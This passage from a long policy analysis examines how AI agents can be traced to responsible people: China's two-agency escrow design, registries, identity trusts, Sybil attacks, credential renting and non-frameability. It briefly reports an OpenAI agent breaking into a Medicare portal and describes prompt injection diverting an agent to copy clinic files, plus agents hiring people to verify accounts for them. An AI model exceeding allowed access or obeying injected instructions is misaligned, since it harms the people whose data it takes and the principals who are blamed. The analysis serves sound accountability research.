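5. **Trace.** A legal authority compels SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent. It then compels the ministry's service to name the person to whom the number belongs.

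For a company, the registration authority for businesses takes the ministry's place in the first step. Afterwards, the records are distributed as follows:

| Holder | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | the agent's address and a proof for each call | the reference number and the name |
| CNNIC | the agent's address, location and public key | the reference number and the name |
| SIC | the reference number, the patient's identifier, and the keys and addresses of all their agents | the name |
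| Ministry's identity service | the reference number and the name | any record of the agents |
| Legal authority, after a trace | the agent, the reference number and the name | nothing it needs |

The separation between SIC and the ministry is institutional, not cryptographic. The two answer to different parts of the government and have different mandates, but no technical control makes either refuse an improper order. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the legal authority doesn't have to notify the person it has traced.

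In effect, this is a threshold scheme in which two holders must cooperate, except that they hold readable records instead of shares of a key. This difference matters most for tracing in bulk. With encrypted names, only the clinic's stored pair links a booking to a patient, so an authority that wanted 10,000 names would have to collect 10,000 pairs from the clinics. In the Chinese system, an authority that merged the two agencies' databases could name the owner of every registered agent at once.

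Each agency can log its own step of a trace, but nobody can currently join the logs into one account, because whoever did so would hold both halves of the trace. He and colleagues therefore withdraw any claim that every trace is auditable, although later in the paper they still call the path auditable when comparing it with the European Union's identity wallet. An overseer could at least compare totals without seeing any names. If the ministry had named people for 900 of SIC's reference numbers in a year when SIC handed over only 500, something would be wrong. The comparison wouldn't catch an improper order that went through both agencies.

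### How it treats short-lived agents

The principal must register each new agent separately. He and colleagues see this as an advantage because the patient knowingly accepts responsibility when registering the agent, but it would be tedious for an agent that exists for 90 seconds. It is more practical for the patient to register one assistant on their phone and let it start sub-agents, which share its key pair and registration if they share its connector.

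As with any shared key, a trace then leads to the patient but not to the sub-agent that copied the files. This is enough for a lawsuit, but less useful to an investigator who wants to know whether the patient's instructions, a faulty sub-agent or a malicious web page caused the theft.

The system protects patients from clinics less well than anonymous credentials do. An agent's address is public and the same everywhere, so a dozen addiction clinics could compare records and see that one agent had contacted all of them. He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's actions can reveal its owner, for example when it books one household's appointments. SIC can also see which agents belong to the same patient, because they share a reference number. Giving each agent a separate number would prevent this but make it harder to cut off or trace all of a person's agents together.

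### Whether the system is running

He and colleagues wrote before the launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, and report no operating data. It is unconfirmed whether the launch took place. Several other Chinese projects for identifying agents have become public since July, and it would be easy to mistake one of them for this system:

- In July, the organisers of a meeting in Beijing released seven guidance standards for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, and issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes, according to 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai.
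- The research academy CAICT began a trial of its own agent-identity network in Xiamen on 18 September, following one in Beijing. The local newspaper's account, 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), describes registration, identity checks and address lookup. The network has also opened to the public, as the Securities Times reports in 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.
- CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud introduced a platform called ATI, which the technology site IT168 covered on 9 October in IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). It identifies agents through internet domain names, two certificates and a tamper-proof log of registrations. CNNIC also takes part in He and colleagues' system, but ATI has a different design, and neither SIC nor the ministry is among the participants that IT168 lists.
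- On 4 November, a forum at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen saw the release of a platform for registering agent identities and looking them up. The Science and Technology Daily's report, 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过* (2026), doesn't name the operator, so the platform may or may not have a connection to SIC.

The paper's first author, Yifan He, runs Red Date Technology, which owns part of the joint venture that operates the system. In *Chinese blockchain and crypto trends to watch with Yifan He*, an undated interview with Ozelli, he said the company was still "in the process of setting up" identity infrastructure for agents in China and Hong Kong. The interview refers to events of April 2026, so it may well predate the planned launch.

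He and colleagues committed in advance to the questions that a later version of their paper should answer, including how often agents misbehaved and how many traces the authorities made. They warn that a count of zero would prove little, since it could mean that the system deters abuse or that hardly anyone uses it. Some of the figures are government data, which they may be able to publish only as a range or not at all.

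### A registry or a bank instead of the state

Hadfield and colleagues describe a proposal that came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, and standards and regulatory bodies. Under the proposal, an agent's principal registers the agent with a third-party registry and receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier means little to a service that sees it, such as a clinic, but the registry can connect it to a legally responsible person.

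The registry may also keep an agent profile, which lists the underlying model, the provider, the principal, the agent's permissions, and who approved them. A clinic could ignore all of this, check only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular entries. A neutral third party could protect the most sensitive entries by holding them in a data escrow and disclosing them through due process of law after an agent has caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues say industry could start on this using existing standards, without new legislation.

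The proposal is less definite than the Chinese one about who can obtain a name. In one passage, the services that dealt with an agent, and other third parties, can trace it by sending requests to the registry "as necessary". In another, data escrow with legal process could be added for further privacy. A registry that answered any clinic that complained would quickly help the clinic with 40 false bookings, but it would also give a stalker or a debt collector a way to find people. Hadfield and colleagues also don't specify which two parties "pairwise" refers to. If the identifier were the same for all services, as the comparison with number plates suggests, clinics could use it to follow a patient's agent, which they couldn't do if it differed for each service.

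SpruceID, which sells digital identity software to governments, describes a related model in *Who Sent This Agent?* An agent would carry a wallet of credentials from several issuers. The credential that binds it to a person would come from an identity trust, a regulated intermediary such as a bank or a fiduciary. The trust would know whose agent it was and would disclose this only under defined conditions, much as banks already answer lawful requests for information about customers. The paper isn't independent support for the registry proposal, because it is based on a talk that SpruceID's chief executive, Wayne Chang, gave at the same workshop. The company could also expect business from either scheme.

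SpruceID offers this partly as a protection against governments, because an agency that both issued the credentials and ran the infrastructure behind them could watch every transaction. A bank can't do that if the clinic can check the credential without contacting it. But the bank holds both halves of the link, so one order to the bank is enough to get the name, whereas the Chinese design needs two orders. The patient's protection is the ability to choose among trusts and perhaps pick one that contests weak requests. An identity trust could also hold one share of a threshold key instead of a customer list, although SpruceID doesn't propose this.

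### Choosing among three architectures

He et al. compare their state escrow with two alternatives. In the user-sovereign architecture, led by the EU wallet, people hold their own credentials and decide what to disclose. In the cryptographic-threshold architecture, k of n parties must cooperate to reveal a name. He et al. would base the choice on whether private companies or the state poses the greater threat to the people who use agents.

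If the main danger comes from companies, escrow is attractive because none of them would hold people's names. If it comes from the state, people should keep control of their own credentials. The choice can also depend on how serious the legal consequences of the agents' actions are and whether courts really constrain the authority that does the tracing. Where courts don't, He and colleagues advise, "do not deploy escrow here".

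One objection to the user-sovereign architecture is that a dishonest principal can decline to disclose anything. EU law prohibits issuers from tracking how people use their wallets, but the technology doesn't enforce this. Credentials in the formats now in use carry the same issuer signature each time the user presents them, so an issuer that saw one presentation could recognise the user.

He et al. concede that a threshold scheme resists abuse better than their own, but give several reasons for not using one. Institutions across the country would have to manage, replace and recover key shares, and enough holders would have to be available whenever a court ordered a legitimate trace. The state would in practice appoint the holders anyway. Finally, the division between agencies already existed because the ministry's identity service returned a reference number instead of a name, whereas a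 threshold scheme would have required rebuilding a national service.

The last reason explains the choice but doesn't justify it, and the third isn't a property of threshold schemes. The mathematics allows a country to give one share to a bar association or a data protection authority that the government can't dismiss. Whether a government would agree is a political matter. He and colleagues' own system suggests that this government preferred to keep both shares.

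### The argument for escrow, premise by premise

The case for escrow, whoever the custodian is, can be set out in five premises:

1. Some agents do harm serious enough that the victim needs a person to hold responsible.
2. If every agent had to show a name, the companies it dealt with would misuse the names.
3. A custodian can store the link between agent and person safely.
4. Legal process will release the link only when it should.
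5. The arrangement also works when the agent, the service and the custodian are in different countries.

It would follow that escrow gives victims their remedy at a lower cost to privacy than showing names to everyone.

The first premise is the attribution thesis, which is strong in a case like stolen medical records but weak in one like an appointment left empty. He and colleagues support it by observing that no major jurisdiction allows large-scale anonymous finance online, and that none that has addressed the question lets fully anonymous agents act with legal consequences. This shows that governments insist on attribution, but not that they are right to, and He and colleagues themselves make an exception for cash.

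Whether Premise 2 holds depends on whom the agent acts for. Someone booking addiction treatment probably worries most about employers, insurers and advertisers, and hiding the name from clinics and platforms helps protect against all three. A journalist whose agent requests documents about police misconduct has more to fear from the ministry that holds half of the link. One national system has to serve both people. He et al. accept that the question of which threat is greater is contested, especially in China, and don't try to settle it.

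### Stored links as a target

Security researchers questioned the third premise before AI agents existed. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson and 14 other security researchers argued against laws that would give governments access to encrypted communications. They said that access mechanisms create a valuable target for attackers, make systems dangerously complex, and set a precedent that entrenches government access. An overlapping group had also argued against such laws in 1997.

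He and colleagues consider the first argument answered, because a thief who breaks into one agency gets only half of the link. Suppose, for illustration, that any custodian has a 2% chance of a complete leak each year. A single registry then has about an 18% chance of exposing everyone over ten years. If two independent custodians each hold half of the link, the chance that both leak in the same year is only 0.04%. But the reference numbers don't change, so a half that leaks in 2027 can be joined to one that leaks in 2034. The chance that both leak within ten years is about 3.3%, which is still much lower than 18% but higher than 0.04% a year suggests.

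Spreading people over many identity trusts prevents any single theft from exposing everybody. With 50 trusts of equal size, each with the same 2% annual risk, an average of 2% of people still lose their anonymity each year, exactly as with one registry. At least one trust leaks in about 64% of years, but each leak affects only a fiftieth of the population.

The legal authority, which is outside both agencies, might be a better first target for an attacker than either of them. It receives the complete link each time it makes a trace, and if it keeps its case files, it gradually builds up the list that the split was meant to avoid.

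He and colleagues claim only a partial answer to the argument about complexity. They rely on a separation between institutions instead of a new cryptographic protocol, which avoids one source of mistakes. But the system still has a connector on every principal's device, redirects between two apps, a credential for every agent and a check at every service, and each of these can contain errors. They don't answer the argument about precedent. They promise to address it when they assess the Chinese case, but that assessment discusses what the state can compel instead.

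### When one state can compel both halves

The argument about precedent bears on premise 4. Once a country has built a way to trace agents, a later government can use it more widely without building anything new, by changing the list of permitted purposes or making registration compulsory. He and colleagues say that registration is voluntary under present Chinese law and that they can't know whether this will last. Even without a new law, registration becomes hard to avoid if most services demand it.

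A single state can also compel both agencies for a purpose that its own law allows but a stricter court would have refused. He and colleagues call this the design's main limitation. Two orders take more work than one and leave two sets of paperwork, which may deter an official acting alone but would not be much of an obstacle to a government determined to get the name.

The uses of tracing could also expand for good reasons. If an authority may trace agents only for serious crimes, victims of lesser ones will ask it for help too. The clinic with 40 false bookings, for example, can't trace anyone itself under the Chinese design, so it would reasonably ask the authorities to accept smaller cases. Each request may be fair, but together they could make an exceptional power routine and extend it to civil disputes and administrative offences. He and colleagues recommend an independent oversight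 body with enforcement powers, permissions that lapse unless renewed, and published totals of traces, all of which they present as reforms the system still needs.

The registry and the identity trusts have a milder form of the same problem. A court can order a private custodian to disclose names, just as it can order an agency to, and a legislature can widen the grounds for disclosure. But a private custodian may challenge an order in court, while SIC would have to resist its own government.

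### Requests from abroad

The problem with premise 5 is that agents cross borders more easily than court orders do. Suppose the clinic is in one country, and the agent that copied its files has a principal who registered in another. The custodian in the second country receives a request for the principal's name. If it honours every foreign request, a government with compliant courts can find out who sent an agent to a dissident website. If it refuses every request, thieves can register abroad to avoid being identified, and the clinic's patients have no redress.

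He and colleagues argue that a country whose courts constrain the authorities must refuse requests from a country whose courts do not, unless the request has gone through an equivalent legal process. They therefore predict that the agent economy will split between these two groups of countries, and they propose testing this against the pattern of future international agreements. No agreement on recognising agent identities exists yet.

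CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* reports that on 17 July China's internet regulator and other organisations proposed a global initiative on mutual trust and interconnection between agents. At the Wuzhen forum in November, according to 科技日报, participants called for open international standards and a trust framework covering how agents discover each other, negotiate and act. But for a country, accepting a foreign agent's credential is a much smaller commitment than naming one of its own citizens, and countries could easily agree to the first without the second. The clinic would then have valid proof that a verified person had sent the agent, but no way to find out who that person was.

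## When the credential points to the wrong person

Suppose the two countries do cooperate, and the trace of the agent that copied the clinic's files leads to a bus driver who has had health insurance for years. She says she has never heard of the clinic, though every signature is valid and every custodian followed the law.

She may be telling the truth. The trace connected the copying to an agent's key, and the key to an insured person. He et al. build attribution from these two links, from action to agent and from agent to principal, and concede that the person identified may not be responsible. The records don't link the principal to whoever really controlled the agent, because nobody signed anything to establish that connection.

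### Seven failures that people call forgery

| What went wrong | Link that breaks | Who may take the blame | What could clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit signature | action to agent | the key's rightful holder | a fresh check of the signature, or proof of a flaw in the system |
| Credential issued on false evidence | agent to principal | the person whose documents a fraudster used | enrolment records, such as a photograph of somebody else |
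| Stolen key or credential | action to agent, or principal to controller | the holder | device and login records, an early report of the theft |
| Lent or rented credential | principal to controller | the holder, for the borrower's decisions | messages, payments, one machine using many people's credentials |
| Straw principal | principal to controller | the person whose name is on the agent | records of who paid for the agent, instructed it and kept the proceeds |
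| Honest agent diverted by hostile instructions | principal to controller, for that action only | the principal or the operator | the original instruction and a log of what the agent read |
| Issuer that frames someone | agent to principal | a customer of the issuer | the lack of any signature that only the customer could have made |

A forged signature is the least likely of these, because producing one without the private key is infeasible unless the mathematics or the software has a flaw. In the other six cases the signature is genuine, so checking it again doesn't help the driver.

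If a thief copies the key of the driver's booking agent, another program can sign requests as that agent, but it can do only what the agent's delegation allowed. A thief who takes over the credential on her phone can instead start new agents, each correctly delegated in her name. If a fraudster enrols with someone else's documents, that person may be worse off than the driver in either case. They have no app and no account with the issuer, so they may learn about the credential only when somebody accuses them.

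Someone who rents out a credential becomes the straw principal that a trace later finds, but straw principals may also have enrolled under threat or as a favour to a relative. Straw principals aren't always innocent. If the driver rented out her credential for $10, she was careless and may have broken the law. But she didn't decide to copy medical files, and investigators who treat her as the thief may stop looking for the real one.

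With a diverted agent, the driver did send the agent and the agent did sign the request. It then read a page containing text that its language model wrongly treated as instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks when agents trade and pay, describes how this can trigger a transaction the owner never authorised. The agent shuts down after 90 seconds, so only a log kept elsewhere can show what it read. That log would also record everything else the agent read for the driver, including any medical pages.

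### What the clinic's file proves

In all seven cases the clinic may end up with much the same file, containing a credential, a signed request and, after the trace, a name. The file shows whose credential somebody used, but not who decided to copy the patient records.

A trace is also more likely to name the wrong person when a request is abusive, because people who plan abuse have the most reason to use someone else's credential. Suppose 100,000 people have credentials from the insurer, and strangers control 1,000 of those credentials through theft or renting. If one in 1,000 of the other holders commits abuse and half of the strangers do, there are 99 abusive holders and 500 abusive strangers. If the authorities trace all 599 cases, they get the wrong name in 500 of them, or about 83%, even though rightful holders control 99% of the credentials. These figures are invented, but traces of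 abusive requests will name the wrong person more often than traces of other requests whenever strangers abuse credentials at a higher rate than rightful holders do.

The clinic can protect itself before it knows who was to blame. Refusing the credential stops both the driver and a thief, and the insurer can replace the driver's credential. Suing the driver, however, requires evidence for the third link. He et al. accept that finding the responsible person may take ordinary investigation that no identity system can supply.

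### One attacker with many identities

A misused credential can lead to the wrong person. Many misused credentials together can also defeat the limits that protect the clinic from anonymous visitors, since a rule of one booking per person works only if each identity belongs to a different person. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is the standard account of why this is hard to ensure. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities. Douceur proved that without a trusted central authority such attacks are always possible, except under conditions that large networks can't realistically meet.

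The argument starts from what a service can check by itself. Two strangers can directly prove that they are two only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. Suppose the clinic sends each visitor a puzzle that takes an ordinary phone one minute to solve:

- An attacker whose computer is 40 times as fast solves 40 puzzles in that minute and gets 40 identities. In general, someone with ρ times the minimum resources can present ρ identities.
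- If visitors may take the puzzle whenever they like, an ordinary phone is enough. It solves 40 puzzles in 40 minutes and can go on indefinitely.
- If the clinic also admits anyone whom three accepted visitors vouch for, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

An authority that gives each person exactly one identity avoids all three problems. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* objects that Douceur doesn't explain how the authority would ensure this. In practice, somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is expensive, and the authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

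A limit per person is therefore really a limit per credential, and its strength depends on what one more credential costs an attacker. That is the cheapest of several prices:

c = min(c_enrol, c_steal, c_rent).

If enrolling under false evidence costs 500, stealing a credential costs 60 and renting one costs 10, then c is 10, the lowest of the three. An insurer that introduces iris scans might raise the cost of false enrollment to 5,000, but c would still be 10.

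### Renting out keys in Idena

The best evidence on renting comes from Idena, a blockchain network that launched in August 2019 and tried to give every person one account, one vote and one equal reward. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes, which prevented most people from validating several accounts one after another. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) had warned that people can accumulate identities if they can choose when to be checked. It added that even schemes with simultaneous checks seem to assume a lone attacker with only one body.

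In *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found that Idena's puzzles kept bots out during the period they studied. But operators of large groups of accounts paid people to solve the puzzles while keeping or sharing the private keys to the participants' accounts. Some operators used modified software that hid the keys, so the participants never had them. One operator told the Idena team about more than 500 participants, who solved the puzzles for local currency or found others to do so.

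By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. From January 2020 to May 2022, an account earned between $1.60 and $98 per round, with a median of $14. Ohlhaver and colleagues don't know how much of this the operators passed on.

Idena had tried to prevent people from selling their keys. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings, and anyone with the key could withdraw this money, which canceled the account's verified status. A buyer couldn't trust the seller not to do this after the sale. The risk discouraged outright sales, but an operator could still control people's accounts by paying the same people every round.

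The evidence of shared control is strong, because many accounts in the 31 largest pools acted at the same moment or sent their earnings to the operator. It is less certain that the participants were being exploited. People who knowingly gave an operator their keys to avoid the technical work could produce the same pattern, and Ohlhaver and colleagues rule this out for most accounts partly because they found so few complaints and advertisements. Nikulin founded Idena and two of the three authors hold its tokens, although the findings are unfavorable to the project. The participants' motives matter less for tracing, because in either case the verified person may not have decided what the account did.

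### A marketplace where agents hire people

An agent that needs somebody's identity can also advertise for it. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid tasks for people. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 listings visible on 20 February. Two coders, working separately, marked each listing as relevant to security or not, then sorted the relevant ones into six kinds of abuse. Their agreement was 0.86 for the first decision and 0.81 for the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

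Some listings came close to advertising for straw principals:

- $12 to $15 for opening email and phone accounts, with places for up to 100 workers
- $150 for a verified account on a financial platform
- $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency for registering with an exchange and passing its identity check
- $60 an hour for appearing as somebody else in job interviews and daily meetings

When someone verifies a financial account for a stranger, anyone who later traced the account would find the person who verified it. In the interview job, the worker shows their own face but uses a name supplied by somebody else, so tracing the name would not lead to the worker.

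Mehta and Deshkumar say the abuse is available for a median of $25 per worker, but that figure covers all the listings, abusive or not, except two jokes. The median for the eight listings involving account fraud was $13. The paper counts 35 abusive listings across its six categories but 51 in a later test of automatic filters, and doesn't explain the difference. About a third of all listings came through interfaces meant for programs, which people can use too. The study records offers from the site's first two weeks, not completed deals. Its prices are for similar services, and none is for an agent credential itself.

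*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports a larger audit of the same site, done three months later. Two coders labeled 981 listings from 31 May, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 779 that advertised an actual task, 30.9% asked workers to prove their identity, and 24.4% asked them to sign in to an outside account, verify it or post from it. Many of these requests may be harmless, since a requester can have good reason to check who did the work. But because nearly a third of tasks ask for identification, a worker probably won't find such a request suspicious.

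If a credential that allows one booking also rented for $13, an attacker would pay $520 for 40. That would deter a prankster but not someone who expected to resell the 40 slots for $800. Each false booking would also be traced to a different real person.

### A formal test for framing

Someone who has done nothing, unlike a person who rents out a credential, needs protection from the institutions that issue and trace credentials. Cryptographers call this protection non-frameability. The usual definition goes back to *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2004), and *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues) sets it out as a game.

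The adversary receives the private keys of both the issuer and the opener, the party that traces signatures to members. It may control other members, and it may ask the driver to sign messages of its choice. It then produces a message m, a signature Σ and a proof τ that the driver made the signature. It wins if

1. Verify(m, Σ) = 1, meaning that the signature on m passes the public check;
2. Judge(driver, m, Σ, τ) = 1, meaning that the proof against the driver also passes;
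3. the driver never signed m, and the adversary never obtained her private keys.

A design is non-frameable if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. "Negligible" means the chance shrinks faster than 1/n^k for every fixed k as the key length n grows.

The third condition excludes most of the failures in the table. A thief or a tenant has the driver's keys, and a diverted agent does sign m, so none of these cases counts as framing. A design can therefore pass the test even though a valid trace can still lead the police to the wrong person.

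The test does catch an issuer that can create credentials on its own. In the simple delegation scheme, where only the insurer signs, a dishonest insurer could generate a key pair, sign a credential linking it to the driver, and then sign the request to the clinic. Every check would succeed without any action by the driver, so the adversary would win every time. Requiring the driver's phone to sign each delegation as well would prevent this.

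But the insurer might still lie about which key is the driver's. In the toy group signature, it keeps a file of each customer's name and public key. Suppose the driver's public key is 13. The insurer picks its own private key, 4, computes the matching public key, 2^4 = 16, and files 16 under her name. If it then signs a request with this private key, an honest opener will recover 16 and find the driver's name beside it in the file. *Foundations of Fully Dynamic Group Signatures* (Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues, 2016) assumes a public table of members' keys that anyone can copy and authenticate. The driver could use this table to show that her key is 13, if someone other than the insurer controls its entries.

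He and colleagues claim that nobody can frame an innocent principal in the Chinese system, because linking an agent to a person requires an authenticated exchange with the ministry's identity service. This argument is reasonable against outsiders but weaker against the State Information Center, whose records determine which reference number belongs to an agent. If the center lied to a court and gave the driver's number for somebody else's agent, the ministry would correctly match that number to the driver. To pass the formal test, the system would need evidence of the driver's consent that the center couldn't create.

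The definition can apply to agents as well as people. If a search agent and a booking agent share a key, an intruder who breaks into the search agent also gets the booking agent's key, so the third condition fails and the definition does not protect the booking agent. This matters if different companies supplied the two agents and one company has to pay. Separate keys would help, but an operator that can read both agents' memory could still sign as either.

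Sakai and colleagues point out that non-frameability doesn't prevent people from claiming signatures they didn't make. In what they call proxy confession, the real signer uses persuasion or threats to get another member to forge a proof of authorship and take the blame, in effect recruiting a straw principal after the event. They showed that the most efficient group signature scheme of the time allowed such forgeries, and proposed a modified version that prevents them. Bootle and colleagues found that some schemes let new members produce signatures dated before they had joined, casting suspicion on older members. An issuer can prevent this by tying each membership to the period in which it began. The clinic's own record of when a request arrived would also help.

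### Remedies and their price

A security chip can create a private key and use it without releasing it. This hardware binding would stop a thief from copying the driver's key to 40 machines. But malicious software on her phone could still use the chip to sign, and she could rent out the phone. If the agent runs in an operator's data centre, the chip protects her key from outsiders, but the operator could still misuse it.

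The clinic also has to trust whoever certifies the chips. Douceur noted that systems that recognise machines by built-in keys depend on such an authority even if they don't acknowledge it. People with older or unapproved devices lose access. Hardware can also reduce privacy. He and colleagues report that the European wallet's device certificate adds a persistent identifier, which could link a person's visits.

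Software attestation goes further by having the chip sign a fingerprint of the running program, so the clinic can check that it is an unmodified copy of the assistant app. This helps against a tampered agent but not a diverted one, which still runs the approved software. Otsuka and colleagues similarly point out that a certificate for a running process identifies a trusted process without guaranteeing what it will do next. If clinics accept only a list of approved programs, somebody who writes their own agent can't use it there, and the companies on the list gain power over newcomers. An unusual program version could also help clinics recognise a returning visitor.

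Requiring consent for each action would catch many diversions. The driver's phone would show "Download 9,000 patient files?" and sign only if she agreed. The display has to be separate from the agent, or hostile instructions could change what she sees. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that human approval can keep up with autonomous agents, and arithmetic supports their doubt. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and each takes five seconds to approve, its principal spends 83 minutes approving requests for a task that might take the agent 90 seconds. A more practical arrangement resembles Mao and colleagues' supervised level of autonomy, in which an agent carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction and a person decides on exceptions.

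Requiring people's consent does little to stop them from renting out their credentials. Idena's participants took part personally in every round, yet operators' pools kept growing after the network added watermarks to its puzzles, partly to alert people who were being used. Approvals also leave a detailed record of a person's affairs. Someone who approves requests by reflex may be worse off than if no approval were required, because their signature then appears on an action they didn't understand.

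Public logs could expose an issuer that creates false credentials. The insurer would have to enter each credential in a log that nobody can delete from, and clinics would refuse any credential that wasn't in it. Website certificates already go into such logs. The driver's phone would search the log for credentials in her name, so the insurer could frame her only by publishing an entry that her phone could find. An agent that runs for 90 seconds might finish before the phone checked, but the entry would still give her grounds to dispute the trace.

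A list of names would show everyone when each person used agents. The insurer could replace each name with a code that only that customer's phone can recognise, but a dishonest insurer could then publish a false code. A court should therefore disregard any trace whose entry on the list the driver's phone couldn't have recognised. Even with codes, the list would reveal how many credentials the insurer issued and when. It also wouldn't help people who had never enrolled, because they would have no app on their phones to check for entries in their names.

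The last remedy changes who pays. Bank-card rules in many countries protect customers from liability for payments made after they report a card stolen. A similar rule for agents would give the driver a reason to report a theft quickly and the insurer a reason to cancel the credential at once. But if a thief took her credential at 9:00 and used it at 9:01, she would have no chance to report the theft first. She could also rent the credential out on Monday, collect the money and falsely report it stolen on Friday. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

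A fairer rule would also protect people before they report a theft, by requiring whoever sues them to produce evidence beyond the credential. Either the clinic or the insurer would then bear more of the losses from thefts that nobody notices. An insurer that had to pay would want to detect misuse early, which means watching where its customers' agents go. It might also refuse credentials to people who have old phones or who have reported thefts before, even truthfully.

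## When a service should demand a traceable person

An insurer that tracks where its customers' agents go, or turns away people with old phones, burdens honest people in order to make dishonest ones traceable. The burden is much the same whether an agent is reading a page or transferring a large sum of money. A service should therefore demand a traceable person only when the particular request gives it a reason to.

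### What honest people pay

Suppose the patient's agent uses one pseudonym, P-4471, to ask twelve addiction clinics about free slots and then books at one of them. Although no clinic records a name or a diagnosis, "P-4471, addiction clinic, Thursday 10:20" is health information about somebody, because most people who book such an appointment need treatment. If the patient's employer has seen P-4471 register for a staff training course, it knows who P-4471 is.

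The damage grows with the number of visits that share a pseudonym. Suppose the patient's agents make 100 visits a year, and each visit has an independent 1% chance of exposing the patient's name, perhaps through a leaked form. If nobody can link the visits, the patient loses the privacy of one visit a year on average. If all 100 share one pseudonym, a single leak links the patient's name to all of them. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so the patient loses the privacy of about 63 visits a year on average.

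A profile can also identify someone without a leak. In a city of 500,000, suppose one resident in 50 lives in a certain district, one in 20 is free on Thursday mornings, one in 10 has this insurer, and one in 50 booked a table at a certain restaurant last week. If these facts are unrelated, the number of residents who fit all four is about

500,000 / (50 × 20 × 10 × 50) = 1.

Real facts overlap, so it would usually take a few more of them.

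Giving each agent a fresh key limits each profile to one task, but whoever registers the keys can still link all of a principal's agents. Suppose one of a patient's agents books an addiction appointment, another asks a lawyer about child custody, and a third applies for a driving job. Each service sees only its own request, but anyone who can link the three agents learns things about the patient that an employer or former spouse would pay to know.

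The same link lets a clinic treat 40 dishonest agents as one offender, so a design can't simply remove it, but it can narrow it. The clinic needs to know whether two agents have the same principal at this clinic this week, which it can learn from the weekly nullifier, but it doesn't need to know about the custody case.

Credentials can also reveal which issuers a person deals with. If 8% of residents have this insurer, 2% hold a credential from a certain university and 1% hold one from a certain trade union, an agent that shows all three credentials belongs to one of about eight people in the city, again assuming that the memberships are unrelated. A credential from a refugee agency would, on its own, suggest that the person is a refugee.

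People without an accepted document or device lose access. According to Cloudflare, websites that accept only devices they can verify through hardware exclude people with older devices, and websites that require an Apple or Google account exclude users of less common platforms. If the clinic has 40 slots a week and 5% of its patients lack the required document, it turns away two patients a week, or about 100 a year, even if nobody ever attacks it. An addiction clinic may turn away more, since people in severe difficulty are probably more likely to have lost their papers or phone.

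Identity systems can also burden people who don't use agents. Hadfield and colleagues point out that humans face friction when they have to prove that they aren't AI agents.

### Trace everyone, trace some, or count requests

The broadest demand for identification comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing agents includes "traceable identity" among ten principles, with the aim of establishing "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". Under this principle, agents should have unique, verifiable identifiers and credentials with a limited scope and lifetime.

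The best argument for demanding a traceable person behind every agent is that nobody knows beforehand which agent will do harm. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, for example, was researching medical spending. If a short-lived agent leaves no link to its principal while it is running, an investigator can't get one from it after it has stopped.

This argument strongly supports keeping a record somewhere, but gives little reason to show a name to every service. The principle requires that the other party be able to verify what it is dealing with and that somebody be able to attribute actions afterwards, but it doesn't require names. It also describes lasting credentials as impractical for agents that operators create and destroy rapidly. Its explanation of traceable identity includes no assessment of the loss of privacy. Some contributors also have a commercial interest in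 traceable identity. They include employees of Alibaba and Google DeepMind, and the companion report presents agent-identity products from Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud as examples of good practice.

Hadfield and colleagues argue that "ID requirements should vary by context and be stricter for more consequential actions." They compare this with the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. An agent might have to supply further information before opening an account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological material.

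The advantage of this position is that honest people give up nothing on most visits. Its weakness is that the service judges the stakes but isn't the one that loses privacy. If the clinic demands a passport for every enquiry, it reduces its own risk a little while its patients lose privacy.

Hadfield and colleagues don't sell credentials, but they have relevant ties. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, which funds the magazine that published their article and co-hosted the workshop behind it. He also contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Hadfield is a visiting researcher at Google and holds a fellowship funded by Schmidt Sciences, which also supported the workshop.

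Cloudflare and Mozilla would rather have services judge conduct than identity. Cloudflare wants systems that "prove behavior without proving identity", because websites get both welcome bots and unwelcome humans, so knowing whether a visitor is a bot doesn't show whether it will cause trouble. Mozilla says a website dealing with bots "only needs to know whether you're staying within a reasonable rate limit." Identifying the user adds little here, because a person with a valid passport can also make 40 false bookings.

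Cloudflare and Mozilla both have something to gain from their argument. Cloudflare sells bot management and handles billions of anonymous tokens a day. Mozilla makes a browser that competes on privacy. It also sells a VPN, and it suggests that VPN providers could vouch for visitors. Their argument also covers only harm done at scale, as Mozilla acknowledges, and not an agent that needs just one request to do harm.

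Cloudflare thinks identification works for large crawlers and cloud platforms, whose operators have little privacy to lose and gain more reliable access by signing their requests. It would not require it of people or the assistants acting for them. The disagreement is therefore about whether somebody should hold a link between an ordinary agent and its human principal in case it is needed.

### A rule for deciding

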